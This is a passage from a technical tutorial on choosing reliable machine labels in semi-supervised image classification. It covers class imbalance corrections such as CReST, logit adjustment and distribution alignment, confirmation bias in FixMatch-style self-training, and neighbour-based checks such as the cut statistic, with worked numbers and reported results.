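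These precision figures come from a balanced test set, which overstates precision for the minority classes. With 1,000 test images per class, the rarest class's recall of 8.4% and precision of 97.7% mean that the model labelled about 84 images of that class correctly and wrongly gave the same label to 2 of the 9,000 others. The unlabelled pool had only about 45 images of the rarest class and 11,100 of the others. At the same rates, the model would label about 4 of the 45 correctly and wrongly give that label to 2 or 3 other images, for a precision of around 60%. In one run, the model's recall was higher on the pool than on the test set (22% against 7%), which would put precision nearer 80%. A confidence cutoff would probably remove some of the errors.

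So a confident minority label was usually right, and the main problem was the minority images that never received one. Some got a majority label with enough confidence to pass the cutoff, and others got the right label but fell below it. As in the earlier example with classes A and B, the wrong majority labels barely lower the precision of the majority classes. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification*, propose a measure of this error, the False Head Rate, which is how often a classifier assigns examples of rare classes to common ones. Their example is a classifier that labels a sick patient as healthy.

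Minority labels do not always have high precision, however. Guo, Huang and Li (2026), in *When Noise Meets Long-Tail*, trained a model to label every pixel of noisy sonar images. Its labels were right 57% of the time for rare classes and 73% for common ones. The rare classes were also hard to recognise, because sonar noise blurs small objects into the background.

### Selecting within each class

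The simplest correction is to rank the labels separately within each predicted class and keep the most confident from each. Minority labels are then compared only with one another, so their lower confidence no longer matters. But this method cannot recover a minority image that the classifier has labelled as a majority class, because the image is still ranked with that class.

Keeping the same fraction of each list leaves the classifier's predicted mix as it was. CReST goes further and keeps a larger fraction of the rarer classes. If there are L classes in order of size, with N₁ human-labelled examples in the largest, CReST keeps this fraction of the labels predicted for class l:

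(N_{L+1−l} / N₁)^α

The formula uses the size of the smallest class to set the share of predicted labels kept for the largest, the size of the second smallest for the second largest, and so on. With ten classes, a 100:1 imbalance and α = 1/3, it keeps every label predicted for the smallest class, 43% of those for the fifth largest and 22% of those for the largest. The model then retrains on the enlarged labelled set, and the process repeats.

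Wei and colleagues reported that, in a single run, this raised test recall on the smallest class from 7% to 48%, and on the second smallest from 9% to 47%. Recall fell by about one percentage point on each of the two largest classes. Average recall over all ten classes rose from 65% to 75%.

With α = 0, the method keeps every label, and repeated retraining brought no improvement. With α = 1, recall on the smallest class kept rising after the tenth round, from 55% to 71%, but seven of the other nine classes got much worse and average accuracy fell by 3 points.

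These sampling rates come from the human-labelled set, so they are designed for a pool with the same class mix. If a class is rare among the human labels but common in the pool, CReST still keeps every predicted label for that class.

### A cutoff for each class

Another option is to keep the cutoff but set it separately for each class. The *InPL* experiments showed that lowering a single cutoff for all classes lets in too many wrong majority labels. Separate cutoffs can admit more minority labels without that side effect.

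In the sonar experiments, a fixed cutoff rejected 17.8% of the predictions for rare classes and 9.5% of those for common ones. Guo, Huang and Li replaced it with

cutoff for class c = τ₀ − 0.1 × (1 − accuracy on c) + 0.05 × (predicted share of c / labelled share of c − 1)

where τ₀ is the starting cutoff and accuracy is measured on the human-labelled data. The first adjustment lowers the cutoff for classes the model finds difficult. The second lowers it for classes that the model predicts too rarely in the pool and raises it for those it predicts too often. For example, if τ₀ is 0.95, a class with 60% accuracy that the model predicts half as often as it should gets a cutoff of 0.885.

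With these cutoffs, recall on the rare classes rose from 62.5% to 86.4% and precision from 77.6% to 84.0%. Lowering the cutoff on a fixed model normally reduces precision, but this model was also training on the extra labels and became better at recognising the rare classes.

*ThreshGuide* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoffs more directly, using human-labelled abdominal CT scans. For each organ the model has to outline, it ranks the model's predictions on these scans by confidence and chooses the cutoff that gives the best combination of precision and coverage. With 240 labelled and 1,200 unlabelled scans, the average Dice score, which measures overlap with the true outline, was 85.3, compared with 82.9 for FixMatch and 83.2 for FreeMatch, which adapts its cutoffs using only the model's confidence on unlabelled data. The gain was largest on small organs. The left adrenal gland's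 score rose from 65.0 with FixMatch to 71.9, while the liver's rose from 97.2 to 97.6.

Both methods depend on the labelled data resembling the pool. The sonar formula compares class shares directly, so it wrongly lowers the cutoff for a class that is simply rarer in the pool, as if the model were missing it. The CT method doesn't compare class shares directly, but a cutoff that gives good precision for a class in one mix of classes will not give the same precision in another. CT scans are a favourable case because everyone's organs are in roughly the same places.

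A further problem is that the model trains on the same labelled examples that set its cutoffs. Lyu and colleagues showed that overfitting inflates the logits of minority training examples most, so the check is most over-optimistic for the classes that most need a reliable one. Liu and colleagues found that confidence rose faster on the training scans than on held-out scans, by an amount that varied from organ to organ. They smoothed the cutoffs over time to reduce the effect. Setting aside some labelled examples for choosing the cutoffs would avoid it, if the rare classes have enough examples to spare.

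### Logit adjustment

The corrections so far change which labels the selector keeps. Logit adjustment changes the scores, and can therefore change the labels too. It subtracts the logarithm of each class's share of the training data and adds the logarithm of its share in the target data:

adjusted logit = logit − ln(training share) + ln(target share)

In the 99:1 example, the item with 20-to-1 evidence for the minority had a logit gap of −1.6. Adjusting to a balanced target adds ln 99 = 4.6, which raises the gap to +3.0, so the classifier labels the item "minority" with a confidence of 0.95. A common variant adds the logarithms of the class shares in the training data to the logits during training and leaves them out afterwards, so that the network's own logits don't reflect those shares.

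This follows from Bayes' theorem and is exact if the classifier's probabilities are correct for the training mix and if examples of each class look the same in the training and target data. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions the second condition for rare classes, because a few training examples may not represent the variety within a class.

The first condition fails as well. In *Prior2Posterior*, Bhat, More and colleagues (2024) averaged a trained network's predicted probabilities over its training set to find the class mix it had effectively learned. On an imbalanced CIFAR-100, the network favoured the largest classes even more than their share of the data would justify. They suggest overfitting as a reason. Subtracting this learned mix instead of the class shares worked slightly better. With a 200:1 imbalance, accuracy on a balanced test set was 43.4% without adjustment,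 48.7% using the class shares and 49.6% using the learned mix.

The right target for labelling an imbalanced pool is the pool's own class mix. Most studies adjust to a balanced target instead because they test on balanced data. In the 99:1 pool, only 17% of the items with 20-to-1 evidence for the minority class belong to it, but the balanced adjustment labels them all as minority with a confidence of 0.95, and most of the minority labels near the cutoff are wrong. The pool's mix is usually unknown. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) makes the same point about a method that adjusts to the test data's class shares.

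*Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Tian, Wei and Zhang, 2025) gives a formula that shows the trade-off. For two classes whose scores follow bell curves, it computes how many labels of each class pass a fixed cutoff, given the class shares and the size of the adjustment. Suppose the curves have a standard deviation of 1 and centres 2 apart, 90% of the pool belongs to the majority, the classifier's confidence is calibrated for a balanced mix, and the cutoff is 0.95. The selector then keeps 32% of each class with the right label, but precision is 99.8% for the majority and 84% for the minority, because a small error rate on the large class produces many false minority labels. Shifting the scores by another 0.5 towards the minority raises the share of minority items kept with the right label to 51% and lowers the precision of minority labels to 70%.

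### Distribution alignment

Distribution alignment, a technique from 2019, estimates the classifier's bias from its predictions on the pool. It keeps a running average of each class's predicted probability. For each new prediction, it multiplies each class's probability by the class's target share divided by its running average, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the classifier gives an item probabilities of (0.6, 0.4). The human-labelled data have a 70:30 mix, so the target is (0.7, 0.3), but the running average of the predictions is (0.9, 0.1). The classifier seems to be predicting the first class too often. The correction is:

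- first class: 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.467
- second class: 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 1.2

Dividing both by their sum, 1.667, gives (0.28, 0.72), and the label changes from the first class to the second. This is logit adjustment with the running average in place of the class shares in the training data.

The calculation treats any difference between the average and the target as the classifier's mistake. If 90% of the pool really belongs to the first class, the average was right. The item then had a 60% chance of belonging to the first class, so the correction replaced a label that was probably right with one that is probably wrong, and gave the new label a higher confidence.

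Wei and colleagues added this step to CReST to create CReST+. They also made the target more balanced than the labelled data by raising each share to a power t between 0 and 1 and rescaling. With t = 0.5, the target (0.7, 0.3) becomes (0.60, 0.40), and the example prediction becomes (0.20, 0.80). A lower t helped within one round of training but led to more wrong minority labels, which hurt later rounds. CReST+ therefore starts at t = 1 and lowers it gradually to 0.5.

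The following accuracies are for a balanced test set after equal amounts of training, with a 100:1 imbalance and human labels for 10% of the images:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FixMatch | 67.3% |
| with distribution alignment, t = 1 | 69.7% |
| with logit adjustment | 70.4% |
| with distribution alignment, t = 0.5 | 73.6% |
| with CReST | 74.8% |
| with CReST+ | 78.1% |
| with CReST+ and logit adjustment | 81.2% |

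In these experiments the pool and the labelled data had the same class mix, so every method was tested under the conditions it was designed for.

Later tests found smaller gains. Akiba, Matsuo and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning*, reran CReST+ on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with a different split of labelled and unlabelled images. With a 100:1 imbalance, CReST+ raised FixMatch's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.0%. With a 10:1 imbalance and human labels for 2% of the images, it lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 79.6%. After the correction, the model still over-predicted the largest class and under-predicted the smallest ones. The paper's own method adds a penalty during training when the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled images differs from the class mix of the labelled images. It reached 72.8% in the first setting and 81.9%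 in the second. The researchers warn that it may work less well if the unlabelled images have a different class mix.

### When the pool's mix is unknown

The labelled data often have a different mix of classes from the pool. People may collect extra examples of rare classes for labelling, or the pool may come from another place or time. *Keep It on a Leash* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of traffic cameras, where the share of taxis changes with the hour and the share of private cars with the district. The paper points out that several recent methods only cover a few typical cases, in which the pool's mix is the same as that of the labelled data, uniform or reversed. Another method, SimPro, estimates the pool's mix by counting confident labels, but this fails when the two mixes are very different because many confident labels are wrong.

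Tian and colleagues compared many of the corrections on pools with the same mix as the labelled data and with the reverse mix, where the rarest labelled class is the most common in the pool. These are accuracies on a balanced test set for long-tailed CIFAR-10, with 1,500 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled images in the largest class of each set:

| Method | Same mix | Reverse mix |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 76.5% | 68.9% |
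| FixMatch with logit adjustment | 81.5% | 80.7% |
| FixMatch with logit adjustment and CReST | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| ACR | 84.1% | 89.5% |
| SC-SSL | 86.5% | 90.0% |

FixMatch without a correction did worse on the reversed pool, even though that pool contained many more examples of the classes that are rare in the labelled data. CReST reduced accuracy on the pool it was designed for and raised it by 5 points on the reversed one. A likely reason for the gain is that CReST keeps every label predicted for the rare classes, and the reversed pool contains thousands of real examples of them. A wrong assumption about the class mix can therefore improve the final model if the pool contains many examples of those classes.

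ACR and SC-SSL, the method of Tian and colleagues, both estimate the pool's class mix and match it to a short list of typical mixes. SC-SSL uses an extra classifier during training. Its cutoff for the smaller half of the classes starts at 0.75 if the pool seems to have the same mix as the labelled data and at 0.35 if the mix seems reversed. Using the settings for a reversed pool on one with the same mix lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 84.1%, and the opposite mistake lowered it from 90.0% to 88.5%. On four pools with random mixes, SC-SSL scored between 83% and 85%, one to two points above ACR on most of them.

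Hou and colleagues avoid estimating the class proportions of the unlabelled pool. They keep a label only if the model assigns it to both a lightly and a heavily altered copy of the image, with confidence above the cutoff each time. The kept labels join the human-labelled set, and logit adjustment uses the class counts of this combined set, which are available at every step. On four image datasets, accuracy was up to 16 points higher than with earlier methods. Because the counts include labels assigned by the model, the adjustment depends on how accurate those labels are.

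Someone who needs labels for one particular pool can also estimate its class mix by labelling a random sample by hand, though this works poorly for rare classes. A random sample of 500 items from a 99:1 pool will contain about 5 minority items, but could easily contain 2 or 10. An estimate of twice the true share moves the minority's adjusted logit by ln 2, or about 0.7, which is enough to raise a confidence of 0.90 to 0.95.

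## What happens when a model trains on its most confident labels

Machine labels often go back into the model that produced them. The usual procedure, self-training, is a loop:

1. Train a classifier on the human-labelled examples.
2. Label the pool with it.
3. Keep the labels whose confidence reaches a cutoff.
4. Retrain on the human labels and the kept labels together, then return to step 2.

Each round of training should improve the model a little, because the unlabelled pool contains variation that a few hundred human-labelled examples lack. But the same model produces both the labels and the confidence scores used to select them, so a wrong label that scores above the cutoff becomes training data for the next round.

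### FixMatch's version of the loop

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, ran the loop continuously instead of in rounds. Each training step uses 64 human-labelled images and 448 images from the pool. The network first classifies a lightly altered copy of each pool image, flipped half of the time and shifted by up to 12.5%. If the top probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes the image's pseudo-label. The network then learns to predict the same class for a heavily altered copy, with random distortions and a blanked-out patch. The loss on the pool images is

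(1/448) × Σ [confidence on the light copy ≥ 0.95] × −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the network gives the pseudo-label on the heavy copy. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. FixMatch adds this to the ordinary loss on the human-labelled images, with equal weight.

Confident labels are more useful when the network trains on the heavily augmented copy of the image. If the network gives a class a confidence of 0.96 on the lightly augmented copy, training on that same copy would produce a loss of only 0.04, which hardly changes the network. On the heavily augmented copy, it might give the same class a probability of 0.60, for a loss of 0.51.

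The divisor stays at 448 however many labels pass, so the pool has little influence early in training, when few predictions reach 0.95, and more as the network becomes more confident. Sohn and colleagues suggest that this gives the network a curriculum "for free". A 2013 method instead needed a hand-set schedule that raised the weight of the machine labels from zero. Kage and colleagues explain that too much weight disturbed learning from the human labels, while too little made the machine labels useless.

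FixMatch was far more accurate than older pseudo-labelling. With 250 human labels on CIFAR-10, its test error was 5.1%, compared with 49.8% for the older method run in the same code. With 4,000 labels, the errors were 4.3% and 16.1%. With only 40 labels, FixMatch's error averaged 13.8% and varied with the choice of labelled images, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points over five choices.

### How an error returns with higher confidence

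Suppose that in the human-labelled photographs every chicken stands in a farmyard and every dog sits indoors, and that the pool contains 100 dogs in farmyards. If the classifier's logits for one of these dogs are 0 for cat, 4.5 for chicken and 1 for dog, it labels the dog "chicken" with a confidence of 0.96, and the label passes the cutoff.

Retraining then treats "chicken" as the correct label and raises its logit further. Suppose the new logits are 0, 6.5 and 0.5. The confidence in "chicken" is now 0.996, and the probability of "dog" has dropped from 0.029 to 0.002. The model is also harder to correct, because a later "dog" label would have to close a logit gap of 6 instead of 3.5.

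The other farmyard dogs have similar embeddings, so the retraining affects them too:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Farmyard dogs kept as "chicken" | 10 | 45 |
| Farmyard dogs kept as "dog" | 5 | 2 |
| Real chickens kept as "chicken" | 500 | 800 |
| Precision of the kept "chicken" labels | 98.0% | 94.7% |
| Average confidence of those labels | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Confidence and coverage are higher in the second round than in the first, but precision is lower, and someone has to check labels by hand to find this out. The human-labeled images don't correct the model's mistakes on dogs in farmyards, because none of them shows one.

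When a network trains on labels it predicted itself, it can overfit to the wrong ones. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They tested a simple method with no confidence cutoff, which labeled every pool image and updated the labels after each pass through the data. With 4,000 human labels, the error was 11.4% on CIFAR-10 and 48.5% on CIFAR-100. Adding mixup, which trains on blended images and so lowers confidence, cut these errors to 7.2% and 41.8%.

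With 500 human labels on CIFAR-10, mixup alone still left an error of 32.1%. A batch of 100 images contains about one human label in this setting, so machine labels dominate training. Arazo and colleagues responded by guaranteeing a minimum number of human-labelled images in every batch. FixMatch's 64 human labels per step also limit the influence of machine labels, but only partly. If 60% of the 448 pool images pass the cutoff and 5% of those labels are wrong, each step includes about 13 wrong labels. When there are only 40 human labels in total, the 64 are drawn repeatedly from the same 40 images.

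*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training, and reports that the bias gets worse as human labels become scarcer. Most of the overfitting to wrong labels seems to happen early in training. Extra labels from clustering the images improved the final model, and helped more when they were added early.

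### Right and wrong labels with the same high confidence

Raising the confidence cutoff can't remove all the errors when some wrong labels have confidence as high as right ones. Liu and Liu (2025), in *When Confidence Fails*, found that this is often the case in semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel of an image. They plotted the confidence of right and wrong pixel labels from an overconfident network, and the two groups overlapped heavily at the top of the scale. As human-labelled images became scarcer, the fixed-cutoff method kept more labels, and many more of them were wrong.

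Self-training probably contributes to this overlap. Every kept label becomes a target of 1 for its class, whatever its original confidence, so training raises confidence on right and wrong labels alike. If 5% of the kept labels are wrong and the network fits the whole set, it will be almost 100% confident in labels that are 95% accurate.

*CoVar*, a follow-up to Liu and Liu's work, reports a similar pattern during training on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. With a fixed cutoff, precision was high at first because few labels passed. From the middle of training onward, coverage rose while precision fell, as in the farmyard example.

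### Accurate labels that add little

Labels can also be nearly all correct and still not help. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026) ran one round of self-training on photographs of seven types of sky, such as clear sky, cumulus and mixed cloud. They used the human labels for 1% to 40% of the 10,000 training images. A network pretrained on ImageNet supplied fixed embeddings, so they trained only a small classifier on top.

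After ten passes over the human-labelled images, the classifier labelled the rest. The labels with a confidence of at least 0.95 joined the training set for five more passes. A control model started from the same point and made the same number of extra updates using only the human labels. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Human labels | Coverage at 0.95 | Precision of kept labels | Accuracy of discarded labels | Test accuracy compared with the control |
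|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.5% | 94.6% | 66.4% | −0.3 points |
| 299 | 43.9% | 97.4% | 73.0% | −0.7 points |
| 500 | 53.9% | 96.6% | 69.2% | −0.4 points |
| 1,000 | 57.9% | 97.6% | 71.9% | 0.0 points |
| 2,001 | 63.1% | 97.3% | 72.1% | +0.1 points |
| 3,999 | 66.6% | 97.7% | 71.6% | −0.2 points |

At the smallest budget, the classifier gained 34 machine labels for every human one and did no better than the control. Bou Dagher and colleagues attribute this mainly to which images passed the cutoff. Clear skies made up 21% of the pool but 45% of the kept labels. The cutoff kept 72% of the clear-sky images and 4% of the mixed-cloud ones. After training on 1,000 human labels, the classifier had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.96 on clear sky, the easiest class, and 0.39 on mixed cloud.

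This explanation fits most of the table, but wrong labels may also have mattered in the first row. At an error rate of 5.4%, about 185 of the 3,418 kept labels were wrong, which is more than the 100 human labels. The last row had little room to improve, since training on all 10,000 human labels raised accuracy only from 73.0% to 73.5%. The first row is more informative because 100 human labels gave only 63.5%, which left more room.

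The experiment also left out image alterations. The kept labels had an average confidence of at least 0.98, and the classifier trained on the same unaltered images, so the loss on a typical one was about 0.02, which left little to learn from. FixMatch addresses this problem by training on heavily altered copies. The benchmark is therefore good evidence against simply adding confident labels to the training set, but weaker evidence against FixMatch.

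Human labels for the images with the lowest confidence were more useful for the hard class, mixed cloud. With about 4,000 labels, this method gave an F1 score of 0.51 on that class, compared with 0.38 for randomly chosen images and 0.47 for self-training. Overall accuracy was nearly the same for all three.

### Hard examples that the cutoff discards

On the sky benchmark with 100 human labels, the cutoff discarded about 4,300 correct labels and kept about 3,200 correct ones. It also discarded the labels for most of the mixed-cloud images, where the classifier had the most to learn.

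Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, studied the same problem in cleaning mislabelled datasets. The usual method keeps a label if the model's loss on it is small, meaning the model gives the label a high probability. They trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 in which crowd workers had mislabelled 40% of the images. Some correctly labelled dog images were hard to recognise and had losses as high as those of cat images labelled "dog", so no cutoff on the loss could separate the two groups.

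The two groups did differ in how the probabilities changed during training. For the hard dogs, the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class. For the mislabelled cats, the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster than that of "dog". Pan and colleagues' explanation is that correctly labelled images of a class resemble one another, so they push the network's weights in the same direction and dominate the early updates, and the network memorises the wrong labels later.

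Their method, confidence tracking, records the gap between the probability of the given label and that of each other class after every pass through the data. It then applies the Mann–Kendall test, which compares each value in a series with all earlier ones and checks whether rises outnumber falls by more than chance would explain. A label counts as probably right if all its gaps trend upward. At the significance level they used, six steadily rising values would be enough. The size of the probability doesn't matter, so a label can pass even if the model still gives another class a higher probability.

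Pan and colleagues added the labels chosen this way to those chosen by existing methods. On CIFAR-100, averaged over four kinds of labelling error, the share of correct labels that were kept rose from 69% to 82% for a standard small-loss method and from 85% to 90% for a newer one, while precision stayed about the same. The final models' test accuracy improved less. Averaged over eight settings on the two CIFAR datasets, it rose from 76.9% to 78.5% with the standard method and from 77.9% to 78.5% with the newer one. The gains were larger when the errors were systematic, such as trucks labelled "automobile", than when they were random.

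These labels came from people or from simulated errors, and the method assumes that correct labels outnumber each kind of wrong one. In self-training, the model's confidence in a pseudo-label will tend to rise once the label enters training, whether it is right or wrong, so a rising trend is better evidence before that point. Kage and colleagues describe TCSSL, a self-training method that tracks how much the model's output for each example shifts between updates. The stability of the output was related to accuracy, especially late in training, while confidence was not.

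### Moving the cutoff

The simplest remedies keep confidence as the score and change the cutoff during training. Kage and colleagues describe a 2020 method that ranks the pool by confidence in each round, keeps the top few per cent at first, and takes a larger share in later rounds until it has used every label. FlexMatch gives each class its own cutoff, which is lower for classes with few confident predictions. FreeMatch adapts its cutoffs to the model's overall confidence on the pool. SoftMatch fits a bell curve to the confidence scores and uses it to weight each label.

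*CoVar* compares their test errors on three image collections. The pool of the third, STL-10, includes images from a broader mix than its ten labelled classes:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 4 labels per class | CIFAR-100, 4 labels per class | STL-10, 4 labels per class | STL-10, 25 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 8.3% | 53.4% | 40.7% | 9.8% |
| FlexMatch | 5.1% | 50.1% | 22.2% | 8.7% |
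| FreeMatch | 4.9% | 49.2% | 26.5% | 8.8% |
| SoftMatch | 5.1% | 49.6% | 22.4% | 8.0% |

Adaptive cutoffs help most when human labels are scarcest. The gain probably comes from admitting hard examples earlier. FixMatch's 8.3% error rate on CIFAR-10 is well below the 13.8% in the original paper, so results with 40 labels depend a lot on the details of the experiment. FlexMatch also assumes that all classes are equally common, so on an imbalanced pool it lowers the cutoff for classes that are merely rare, a weakness it shares with the sonar formula.

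A moving cutoff also doesn't change how labels are ranked by confidence within each class, so it cannot discard a wrong label with confidence 0.99 and keep a right one in the same class with confidence 0.97.

### Entropy and calibration

Entropy uses all the class probabilities instead of just the largest. It is −Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ), summed over the classes. A low value means the probability is concentrated on few classes. With two classes, entropy ranks labels in the same order as confidence does.

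With more than two classes, ranking labels by entropy can differ from ranking them by confidence in an unhelpful way. Take two labels in a ten-class problem, both with a confidence of 0.90. In the first, the other nine classes share the remaining 0.10 equally, and the entropy is 0.54. In the second, one rival class has all of the remaining 0.10, and the entropy is 0.33. An entropy cutoff is therefore more likely to keep the label with the strong rival.

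Another remedy is to calibrate the teacher, the model that produces the labels. Kage and colleagues describe UPS, which trains a calibrated network to filter the labels and relabels the pool only once per round. Temperature scaling would be simpler, but it barely changes the ranking. It would also need fresh human-labelled examples after every round, because training on the kept labels raises confidence, and with 40 human labels there are none to spare. Mixup doesn't need these extra examples because it limits confidence during training.

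### The spread of the remaining probabilities

Liu and Liu's method, Confidence Separable Learning (CSL), and CoVar both look at how the probability left over from the top class is distributed. They prefer an even spread, because a single strong rival suggests that the model is torn between two answers. (Liu and Liu describe this as high "residual dispersion", but they define that quantity as minus the variance, so a high value means an even spread.)

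*CoVar* derives the preference from an ideal output in which the top class has nearly all the probability and the other classes share the rest equally. It measures how far the model's actual output is from this ideal, using the cross-entropy loss, and simplifies the result to

score = −ln(p) + (K − 1)² / (2(1 − p)) × v

where p is the top probability, K is the number of classes and v is the variance of the other probabilities. A lower score means a more reliable label. The first part falls as confidence rises. The second part penalises an uneven spread, and for a given variance the penalty grows as p approaches 1. With two classes there is only one other probability, so v is always zero and the score depends on confidence alone.

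For two labels in a ten-class problem, the formula gives:

| Confidence | Remaining probability | −ln(p) | Penalty | Score | At a 0.95 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | equal across nine classes | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | discarded |
| 0.96 | all on one class | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | kept |

CoVar gives the better score to the label that the fixed cutoff discards. The theory behind this is not conclusive, because the simplification drops a term that depends only on p. Restoring that term would change the scores to 0.54 and 0.42 and reverse the order. Evidence for the method therefore has to come from experiments.

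CoVar plots each prediction as a point whose coordinates are the two parts of the formula with their signs reversed, then splits the batch into two groups instead of applying a cutoff to the score. The group with the higher average coordinates counts as reliable. Labels above that group's average on both coordinates get full weight, and the others get less weight the further they lie from the group's centre. The result depends on which examples are in the batch, which can be a problem when reliable examples of a rare class are scarce.

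The most direct evidence is a comparison on PASCAL VOC, scored by the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes. Training only on labels that both CoVar and a 0.95 confidence cutoff accepted gave a score of 78.9. Adding the labels above the cutoff that CoVar rejected lowered the score to 77.2, while adding the labels below the cutoff that CoVar accepted raised it to 79.8.

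Complete training runs showed modest but consistent gains. Adding CoVar to UniMatch V2, a strong segmentation method, raised the score by 1.1 to 1.3 points on PASCAL VOC and by 1.1 to 1.5 on Cityscapes (street scenes). Training took about 24% longer. For whole-image classification, CoVar's errors in the four columns of the earlier table were 4.8%, 47.5%, 22.1% and 8.7%. It clearly beat the adaptive cutoffs on CIFAR-100 and matched the best of them on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10 with 4 labels per class, but had a higher error than SoftMatch on STL-10 with 25 labels per class.

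*CoVar* also reports that replacing the variance with entropy raised the CIFAR-10 error from 4.8% to 15.2%. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the entropy version did much worse than SimPLE alone (5.9%), the method to which CoVar was added in these classification tests.

Only part of CSL's improvement comes from its selection step. With 92 human-labelled images from PASCAL VOC, the baseline scored 72.9. The new selection rule raised this to 73.8, and gradual weights to 74.2. The full method scored 76.8 because it also hides patches of the reliably labelled areas and trains the network to infer them from their surroundings. With 732 labelled images, selection and weights together added 1.2 of the 2.3 points gained.

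CSL and *CoVar* both represent each image as a point made of two numbers computed from the softmax output, so two images with the same class probabilities land on the same point however differently the network represents them internally. Both papers describe their method as working in a "feature space", and *CoVar* calls the points embeddings, but they are not the network's internal representations of the images. Both methods therefore refine softmax confidence and do not select labels by distance between those representations.

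After retraining, for example, the model gave the farmyard dog probabilities of 0.996 for chicken, 0.0025 for dog and 0.0015 for cat. CoVar's penalty for the uneven spread between dog and cat is about 0.0001, so "chicken" looks like one of the most reliable labels in the pool. The label also passes any reasonable cutoff on confidence or entropy.

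## Checking a label against its nearest neighbours

The class probabilities for the photograph of the farmyard dog did not show that "chicken" was wrong, but the photographs nearest to it in an embedding space might. If most of them are labelled "dog", then "chicken" is suspect, however confident the classifier is.

This check assumes that examples with similar embeddings usually belong to the same class. It compares each machine label with the machine labels around it, so it needs no human labels. It catches a single error among 20 correctly labelled neighbours, but not a cluster of errors. If an embedding groups photographs by background, the 45 farmyard dogs labelled "chicken" will lie among one another and real chickens, and their labels will all agree. An embedding that groups photographs by animal would place those dogs near the indoor dogs, which would reveal the mistake.

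### The cut statistic

The cut statistic turns this idea into a score. It dates from 2004, as a way to find mislabelled examples in training sets, and Lang and colleagues used it to select weak labels. The calculation has five steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every labelled item and connect each item to its K nearest neighbours. Lang and colleagues used K = 20.
2. Give each connection a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the two embeddings. The weight is 1 for identical embeddings, 0.5 at distance 1 and 0.1 at distance 9.
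3. For each item, add up the weights of its connections to neighbours with a different label. These connections are the "cut" ones, and their total is J.
4. Work out what J would be if the labels were random. If p is the share of the pool's labels that match the item's own, a randomly labelled neighbour disagrees with probability 1 − p. J then has mean μ = (1 − p) × Σw and variance σ² = p(1 − p) × Σw², where the sums run over the item's connections.
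5. Compute Z = (J − μ)/σ, sort the items by Z and keep the lowest-scoring fraction.

A negative Z means that the neighbours disagree with the item's label less than chance would predict. Suppose an item has five neighbours, all at distance 1. Each connection has a weight of 0.5, so the weights add up to 2.5 and their squares to 1.25. If half the pool has the item's label, μ is 1.25 and σ is 0.56. With one disagreeing neighbour, J is 0.5 and Z is (0.5 − 1.25)/0.56 = −1.34. With four disagreeing neighbours, J is 2 and Z is +1.34.

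Distance matters less in this formula than the weights suggest. If all the neighbours are equally far away, the weight cancels out, so five neighbours at distance 100 give the same Z as five at distance 1. An item that belongs to none of the classes and lies far from everything can therefore get an excellent score, as long as its nearest neighbours share its label. The weights only matter when some neighbours are much closer than others. At distances of 9 and 10, they are nearly equal, at 0.100 and 0.091.

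The code that Lang and colleagues published counts each item as one of its own 20 neighbours, at distance 0. The item always agrees with itself and has a weight of 1, so its share of the total weight grows as the other neighbours get farther away. This gives isolated items a less favourable score than the formula above does, even when their neighbours all agree. For example, if half the pool has a given label and every neighbour agrees, the formula gives a Z of −4.47 for 20 equally distant neighbours, whatever the distance. The published code gives −4.38 if the other 19 are at distance 1 and −2.66 if they are at distance 9.

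### The formula favours rare labels

The score depends heavily on how common the item's label is. These are the results for the same five neighbours at distance 1:

| Label's share of the pool | Disagreeing neighbours | J | μ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 of 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −1.34 |
| 50% | 4 of 5 | 2.0 | 1.25 | +1.34 |
| 10% | 3 of 5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −2.24 |
| 10% | 4 of 5 | 2.0 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
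| 90% | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 90% | 1 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.75 |

A rare label with three disagreeing neighbours out of five ranks far ahead of a common label with one. If 10% of the pool holds a label, nine in ten neighbours would disagree on average by chance, so three in five is unusually few. If 90% holds it, one in ten would disagree, so one in five is more than expected. Even when all five neighbours agree, the common label scores only −0.75, the same as the rare label with one supporter in five. This tie occurs with any number of equally distant neighbours, so with 20 the rare label needs four supporters to match a unanimously supported common label.

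This can rank wrong labels above correct ones. Suppose that in some region of the common class, the classifier wrongly gives the rare label to a random quarter of the items. On average, 15 of a mislabelled item's 20 neighbours disagree with its label, which gives a Z of −2.24. A correctly labelled common item whose 20 neighbours all agree gets −1.49, so it ranks as less reliable.

Softmax confidence has the opposite bias when the training data are imbalanced, so switching to the cut statistic may select more minority labels. Their precision needs checking separately.

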